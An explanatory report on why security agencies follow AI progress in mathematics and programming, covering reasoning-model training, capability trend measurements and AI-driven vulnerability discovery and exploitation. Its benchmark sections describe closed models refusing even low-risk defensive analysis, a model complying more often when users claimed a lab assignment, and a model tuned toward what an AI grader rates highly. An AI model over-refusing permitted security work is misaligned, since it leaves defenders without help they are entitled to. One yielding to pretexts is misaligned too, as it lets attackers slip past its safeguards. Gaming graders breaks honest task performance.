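# Why national security agencies take an interest in AI gains in mathematics and programming

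## Reasoning models and the agencies concerned with them

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they pointed to the newest models' success with "previously unsolved problems in the field of mathematics" (quoted in PJ Media, *'Do Not Ignore This'*, 2026).

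Intelligence services have hired mathematicians since at least the 1930s, because encryption relies on mathematics, and programmers for as long as foreign governments have kept secrets on computers. In the mid-2020s, commercial AI models became good at both kinds of work. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. According to RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), most discoveries will continue to come from firms and academics who use commercial models, and will then spread quickly, including to America's rivals. A signals intelligence agency that once trained its best codebreakers in-house therefore has to watch what companies release.

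### What a reasoning model is

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Earlier models, such as the original GPT-4 of 2023, usually began their answer at once. This works for a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, but it works badly for a problem whose answer depends on several earlier results, because the model has to produce the answer before it has written down any of them. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that a model often did better if the user's prompt included worked examples with the steps written out.

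A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, made the approach widely known. A reasoning model might be asked, for example, for the last digit of 7 to the power 2026, a number with more than 1,700 digits that is impractical to multiply out by hand. It might start with the small powers, 7, 49, 343 and 2,401, and note that they end in 7, 9, 3 and 1. The next power ends in 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four powers. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is the second digit in the cycle, 9. The model might then check the rule on a smaller case, 7 to the power 6, which is 117,649 and also ends in 9.

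Developers get this behaviour largely by training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, software marks them, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely next time. No person has to grade the steps. Over many rounds, steps such as trying a second approach or rechecking a sum become common, because attempts that include them succeed more often. The operator can also increase accuracy, up to a point, by letting the model write for longer, which uses more computing time.

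The training method largely explains why AI improved so fast at mathematics and programming. RAND notes that AI does best where a machine can check the answer, as in a mathematical proof. Much of an intelligence agency's technical work has the same property. An attempt to break into a computer either gains access or fails, and a proposed decryption either produces readable text or does not. Judgments about what a foreign leader intends can't be checked this way, so the training method gives no reason to expect equal progress there.

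### The vocabulary of flaws, keys and weights

A technology or skill is dual-use when it serves both civilian or defensive purposes and military or harmful ones. The standard example is finding flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something it should not, such as release a file without requiring a password. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Someone who wants to report a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it start with the same search, so a model that speeds up the search helps both.

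CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that encryption uses mathematical methods to scramble information so that nobody without the decryption key can read it. To make a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to compute a tag for a message or a software update. Anyone can then check that the tag came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered the contents since. Someone who could forge signatures could pass off hostile software as an update from the real maker. The widely used methods depend on problems that mathematicians believe are hard, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A better method for solving such a problem, found by a person or a machine, could in principle weaken a system that has no programming mistakes.

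An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send requests to servers the company controls, so the company can refuse a request or cut off a customer. A company that publishes a model's weights has no such control over the copies other people run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, about four months after o1 appeared.

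### What each agency does

The NSA collects foreign signals, meaning communications and other electronic emissions, and protects the US government's secrets. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from June 2026, describes it as the signals intelligence and cyber security agency of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its director is also the "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks, which officials call national security systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on protecting frontier models from theft and from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The work could include vetting staff, hardening data centres and running joint exercises in which testers play the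 attacker. The centre is also contributing expertise to a study of how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems, so the agency is a prospective customer too. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, the NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

US Cyber Command directs and coordinates military operations in cyberspace. General Joshua Rudd heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, so one officer is responsible for reading foreign communications, defending the most sensitive American networks and taking military action against other countries' networks.

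CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and gives security guidance to 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, but has no spying mission. Its strongest tool is the power to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. Nick Andersen, then its executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told a conference in October 2025 that CISA also treats those directives as signals to everyone else, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). CISA wants AI to provide defensive tools that it can pass on to agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. According to *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a bulletin from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors, CISA has also published a review of the software flaws of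 fiscal years 2024 and 2025 as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery becomes widespread. CISA may lack the capacity for this work, since Horizon reported that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had its third acting director in a row.

ONCD is a White House office of a few dozen people whose job is coordination. Congress created it in January 2021, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, has called it well placed to lead the national effort against the threat quantum computers pose to cryptography. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, complained at the same October 2025 conference that there had been "no single coordinating authority" for cyber matters. By the following June, his office had reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, while Horizon found that the cyber staff of the National Security Council, the older coordinating body, had not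 been central to it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is responsible for measuring what AI models can do. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and tests models for abilities that bear on national security, including cyber and biological ones. It has also tested foreign models, including DeepSeek V4. Horizon reported doubt about CAISI's future because the June order gave NIST only a consulting role and some testing appeared to be moving towards the NSA. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

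Britain divides the work in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises government, companies and the public on defence. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so Britain also houses defence and interception in one organisation. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters the day after the American statement that it underscored the need to move quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the closer counterpart to CAISI. It studies and tests frontier models, often before release, and runs no intelligence operations.

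The set of agencies concerned with reasoning models changes quickly. Horizon observed that the US Treasury had little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026. By June it was to lead a clearinghouse that would scan software for vulnerabilities and prioritize repairs, because its secretary, Scott Bessent, had become alarmed about what a new model might do to banks.

### Agencies that both attack and defend

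That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026 and withheld from general release. The company instead gave it to selected partners to find and repair flaws in important software. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* quotes a person familiar with the thinking of several intelligence agencies: "They want secure code and to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well." Securing code is defensive, but finding vulnerabilities can serve attack or defense, and Defense One adds that agencies already stockpile exploits for future use.

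Friend and foe often run the same software, so a new vulnerability that analysts find in an enemy's network may also exist in an American power company's. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, expected "a real equity conversation", since the government must be able to defend at home against whatever it exploits abroad. Under the government's standing Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies weigh whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Keeping it makes sense only as long as nobody else is likely to find it. Adamski also remarked that when a model of this type appears, others usually follow soon. If so, a rival with a comparable model may find the same zero-day within months. An agency would then have less time to use each flaw, even with more to choose from, so keeping one secret would be less valuable and the case for early repair would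 be stronger.

Rivals can also acquire the skill. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that AI companies based in China were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American developers. Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets priorities for collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. So the NSA may want a new model for its own analysts and fear what others could do with it, and it has to find out how close foreign copies are to matching it.

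The public evidence for these motives is uneven. Agencies publish their defensive advice under their own names, and the June directives are official documents. Evidence of interest in offensive use comes mostly from unnamed sources and former officials, which is normal for intelligence work but leaves the extent of that interest unknown. The intelligence agencies were also interested in an Anthropic model to which their access was not assured. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had declined to ease its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", the White House ordered agencies to phase out its tools, and the company went to court.

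### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

Since autumn 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" or "SI" for what nearly everyone else calls "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that President Trump proposed the change at the United Nations on 22 September, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires the new terms in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

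Readers could misread the term, because researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a system better than humans at every conceivable mental task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. The order does not claim that any particular model meets that standard. Its third section, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, defines SI as whatever falls under "artificial intelligence" in existing law, at section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. A simple spam filter that met that legal definition would therefore count as SI.

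When the NSA wrote in December of "frontier SI companies", it meant companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and was not announcing that they had built a superhuman mind. News outlets handle the term differently. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) keeps "SI", while *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes the same joint statement with "[AI]" instead. Names have changed as well. CAISI became CAISSI, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

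Older documents still use the old term. The June order uses the phrase "advanced AI capabilities", and the September warning about distillation, issued three weeks before the renaming, has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The new term may spread beyond government. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make it mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) noted that a binding rule could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which might be wider or narrower than the present one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm note, explains that only Congress can enact the new definition.

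## Why steady gains in mathematics and programming can look like jumps

Officials mostly learn of new AI abilities from announcements, such as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, but models improve more smoothly than these announcements suggest. If a model becomes slightly more reliable at each step of a job, it can go from nearly always failing the job to usually finishing it. This looks like a jump to anyone who looks only at finished jobs.

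### Training on answers a computer can check

Training a model on its own scored attempts is usually called reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem with a suite of tests. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its intermediate reasoning, and software runs the programs. Two pass every test and score 1. The other 14 score 0, so the average is 0.125. The training procedure subtracts that average from each score, which leaves +0.875 for a pass and −0.125 for a failure. It then changes the model's weights to make the words in the passing attempts somewhat more likely on similar problems and the words in the failed attempts slightly less likely. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version of this method.

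The score covers the whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt gets the same credit as the idea that solved the problem. Over many thousands of problems, good ideas get more credit than detours because they turn up in passing attempts more often.

A mathematical proof needs a different check from a program or a calculation. Developers can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step and rejects any proof with a gap. Lean can't establish that the formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask, and people still have to assess a verified result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out.

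These checks take so little computing that a developer can score attempts by the million. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A laboratory might wait a year for a single score. Developers can have a second model grade such work, but training then favours whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is good. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, complained of something similar in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Based on his own impressions and other users' reactions, he said it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

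METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, has tested for the same weakness directly. In November 2026 it had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models are also weak at some programming tasks. Coding agents are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Perhaps this is because a large live system has to meet demands that no quick test covers.

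### A hundred tries at one problem

A cheap check also helps after training, because a user can run the model many times and keep whatever passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. So someone who can pay for 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of solving a problem with a model that fails it 98% of the time. At p = 0.1%, that chance would be less than 10%. A test that gave the model one try per problem would barely show the improvement from 0.1% to 2%.

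The same calculation applies during training. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a batch of 16 contains a success less than 2% of the time. If the chance is 2%, a batch contains a success 28% of the time. Training therefore starts to work on a type of problem once the model can occasionally solve it by luck. This is a real source of acceleration, and it can make progress on that type of problem look slow for a long time and then fast.

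A model's attempts at a task are never fully independent, because they all come from the same weights and share the same gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks. Given METR's results, ten attempts would solve about two-thirds, and further attempts would add little. But METR normally runs each task six times, too few to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task fails six times in a row 89% of the time, so it might solve some of the "always failed" tasks if given a few hundred attempts.

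The check also has to reject nearly all wrong answers. A hundred attempts at p = 2% produce, on average, two right answers and 98 wrong ones. If the check passes 5% of the wrong answers, about five get through with the two right ones, so most of what the user keeps is wrong. If it passes only one in a thousand, about 95% of what the user keeps is right. More attempts don't make up for a bad check, because they increase right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

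The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how OpenAI embarrassed itself in October 2025 by presenting a good literature search as a mathematical breakthrough. Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and nobody had checked whether the results were new.

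In security work, the value of repeated tries also depends on where they happen. An attacker can run an exploit a hundred times against their own copy of the target software, but on a live network the first failure may alert the defender.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Most serious technical work consists of many steps that depend on one another. If each step succeeds with probability r, and any failure ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability r^n.

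| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% on single steps seems to have made a modest gain, but it goes from usually failing the 32-step job to usually completing it. As the last column shows, halving the error rate lets a model handle a job about twice as long. If developers cut the error rate by the same percentage every month, the length of job a model can manage will double at regular intervals, without any breakthrough.

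This fits with earlier agents, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported struggled more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge needed for single steps. The formula underestimates the success rate when a model can notice a mistake and go back. Suppose a model that is 95% reliable at each step gets a second, independent try whenever a perfect check finds a mistake. Its reliability per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes 32 steps about 92% of the time. A programmer can get that kind of check by running the tests after every change, but a strategist may learn only at the end whether a plan worked.

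### What FrontierMath and METR's time horizons measured

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer that software can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

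The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after a review that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that answered a faulty problem correctly could have lost the point in 2025, so the 5% may be somewhat too low. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had errors at about the same rate as the rest, a model able to solve the problems without errors would have scored over half on the original set. A better explanation for the steep rise is that Epoch chose problems of about equal difficulty. Models can improve for years without scoring on such a test, then pass most of it within a few releases, after which it can't measure further progress.

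METR's time horizon covers a wider range of difficulty. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and records how long successful attempts take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

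METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks hard enough to set an upper limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this task suite are unreliable.

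The scale can also make progress look faster or slower. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both take up the same height on METR's chart. GPT-4 and o1 sit near opposite ends of that easy stretch, so the gain between them was probably smaller than the chart suggests. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed.

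METR has since added much longer tasks, some open-ended. The 20 November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

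Critics doubt that such tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that software scores all of them, that none involves other agents, and that METR's human comparison group is small and biased. METR has conceded part of this, since it found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Data from inside companies also support these doubts. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. That is close to even odds, but METR's figure for even odds was a working week, more than ten times as long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, requires 80% success and finds that agents reach it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at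 real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard for an employee.

Employers should take these results seriously, but the results are less reassuring to an agency that worries about self-contained work with a clear test of success, such as searching a program for flaws. METR's tasks resemble that work more than they resemble an office job.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

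On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because OpenAI left out results it thought minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

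Here a company ran a model on thousands of problems and needed a way to separate the good answers from the bad. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. For the rest, someone has to read the argument, which is slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible.

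OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says, citing the company, that an internal audit found the problem, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but this includes only faults found by then, in a collection that few people had read. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI's outside advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings when they appeared. The findings include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computing problems are hard to solve even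 approximately.

The release made the progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had said in September that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but had not named them, so hundreds of results that had accumulated inside the company became public on one day.

A larger claim followed in November, when Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would be among the most important results in the history of mathematics. A Lean proof is much easier to check than a prose one, but a line in a newsletter is weak evidence for a result of that size.

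### How much warning a steady trend gives

If models can do one-hour tasks, their horizon has to double about 5.3 times before they can do 40-hour ones. An agency trying to predict when that will happen would get very different dates from different doubling times. At METR's 89 days per doubling, it takes about 16 months. At four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart, it takes 21 months. At 207 days, just under the seven months in the original paper, it takes 36. Growth so far has been closer to the faster rates. The horizon grew sixtyfold in 21 months, from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to a 40-hour working week for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That is one doubling every 3.6 months, although METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

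The agency would probably get less notice than this, because METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and has skipped some notable releases. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR's staff could examine them only because Anthropic gave them access.

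A determined user doesn't have to wait for 50% reliability, either. In the many-steps formula, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 2% chance of completing a task of about 5.6 hours, and 100 independent tries with a good check would raise this to 87%. The horizon would take ten months to reach 5.6 hours, at two and a half doublings of four months each. Ten months is a high estimate of the user's head start, because GPT-5's attempts were far from independent. Still, an agency that waits until a model usually succeeds at a dangerous task will be late. It would learn more from the model's reliability on single steps and its rare successes over many tries.

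### Whether Mythos was a jump

Some forecasters expected a real jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning could bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers did expand it, but he found that the horizon's doubling time shortened to around 135 days without any very large jump.

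The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, has also risen steadily. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The straight line on Epoch's chart and the exponential growth in METR's task lengths therefore describe much the same progress.

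Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in May 2026 that Mythos was close to the existing trend. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time predicts about 17 hours for a model two months later. METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, so its chart can't show whether Mythos was on trend or far above it. A year earlier, Marcus had argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the chart's premise was flawed because it rates a problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it. If that criticism is right, the chart is poor evidence for either a smooth trend or a jump.

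Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, which provides evidence that progress has sped up. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this was a valid case until METR added the unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replots the same scores as a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also fits well. With so few models, the result depends heavily on where one draws the lines.

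Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't redo the analysis properly. The index also rests on well-specified tests, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. That would help explain why the two indices differ, since a company that starts behind can speed up sharply while the best score in the industry keeps rising along the same trend. Mythos may well have been a jump for Anthropic, but the public scores for the industry as a whole fit fast and fairly steady progress. The unreleased models are the main reason to suspect that this progress is speeding up.

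## From programming skill to breaking into computer systems

Breaking into a computer system through an unknown flaw takes roughly five steps. The intruder reads the software's code, suspects a flaw, confirms it, builds an exploit, and then moves through the network from the first computer to the ones that hold something valuable. Many intruders skip most of this by stealing a password. The full sequence used to require rare experts, but AI models have now carried out every part of it in tests.

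### The five steps

Suppose a program opens picture files. Each file starts with a number that gives the picture's size, and the program sets aside that much memory. Someone reading the code notices that the program never compares the stated size with the amount of data that follows. They suspect that a file with a false number could make the program write outside the memory it set aside. To test this, they make such a file, open it in the program and see whether the program crashes. Security researchers call a minimal demonstration like this a proof of concept.

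Crashing a program disrupts it but doesn't give an intruder control. To build an exploit, the intruder has to arrange the data so that the program does what they want, and modern systems have several layers of defence against this. An intruder who controls one computer still has to learn what else is on the network, gain further permissions and reach the target, preferably without being detected.

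Programmers already do the first three steps of a break-in when they fix bugs, because they read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong and reproduce the fault. Building an exploit requires knowledge of processors and operating systems that most programmers never need, but it still means writing code that either works or fails. Moving through a network is closer to a system administrator's job. It also requires judgment about what the defenders will notice, which an intruder can't quickly test.

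*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has a model carry out every step up to the exploit. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a proof of concept. A final copy filters out the trivial reports.

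A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The method is to make many attempts and have an easy way to check the results. Here the check is very reliable because a standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic used the earlier Opus 4.6 in this way and sent 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser, all of which were real.

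### Where analysis turns into attack

Defenders and attackers share the early steps, so a company that wants its model to help only defenders has to decide where along the chain the model should stop helping. The benchmark *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested where that point might be and whether current models stop there.

Nearly all of the 430 tasks come from known vulnerabilities in real software, and each has three phases. In the analysis phase, the model gets the source code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also gets a description of the flaw and has to demonstrate it. In the exploit phase, it has to use the flaw for something harmful, such as running its own code on the target or retrieving private data. For one 2016 flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, the analysis describes poor error handling, the proof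 of concept crashes PHP, and a public exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server.

Saebo and colleagues count all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning less work left for an attacker who had it. A level 1 proof only shows that the flaw exists. A level 2 proof lets the attacker cause some limited effect. A level 3 proof provides a strong, reusable means of control, and a level 4 proof already achieves the break-in or needs only trivial changes to do so. The experts put 273 of the 430 proofs at level 3 or 4, so for most of these flaws, correctly demonstrating that the bug is real comes close to providing a working attack.

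To check the scale, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to build exploits with and without a working proof of concept. At level 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 15 of 27 tasks without the proof and 26 with it, while Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro went from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek went from 14 of 24 to 17 and MiMo from 11 to 18. Both models also needed far less computing when they had the proof. But they did fairly well at level 4 even without it, so the scale probably also reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit. Two experts rating the same proof of concept put it on opposite sides of the boundary between levels 2 and 3 about 18% of the time.

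The ten models handled the boundary badly. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit, including the 157 low-risk proofs. GPT-6 Astra did best by allowing nearly all analysis and refusing everything else, which is roughly what a crude rule would do. Claude Opus 5.5 refused almost half of the requests that asked it only to find and explain a flaw. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of low-risk proofs but 76% of high-risk ones. Nearly all of these refusals came from separate filters that the companies run around their models, so the results show little about what the models themselves could do.

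GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests in one subset of tasks, but only 20.8% when the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment.

The three open-weight models refused almost nothing. On tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could verify, the models succeeded at 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones. A defender may therefore get more help from an open model than from a stronger closed one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, found this while responding to a break-in in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help and it switched to open ones.

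The success rates need careful interpretation because most of the exploits that Saebo and colleagues could verify targeted web applications and similar services. Mythos Preview became famous for exploiting browsers and operating systems, which have more layers of defence.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues reported that, when asked, it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit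 the next morning.

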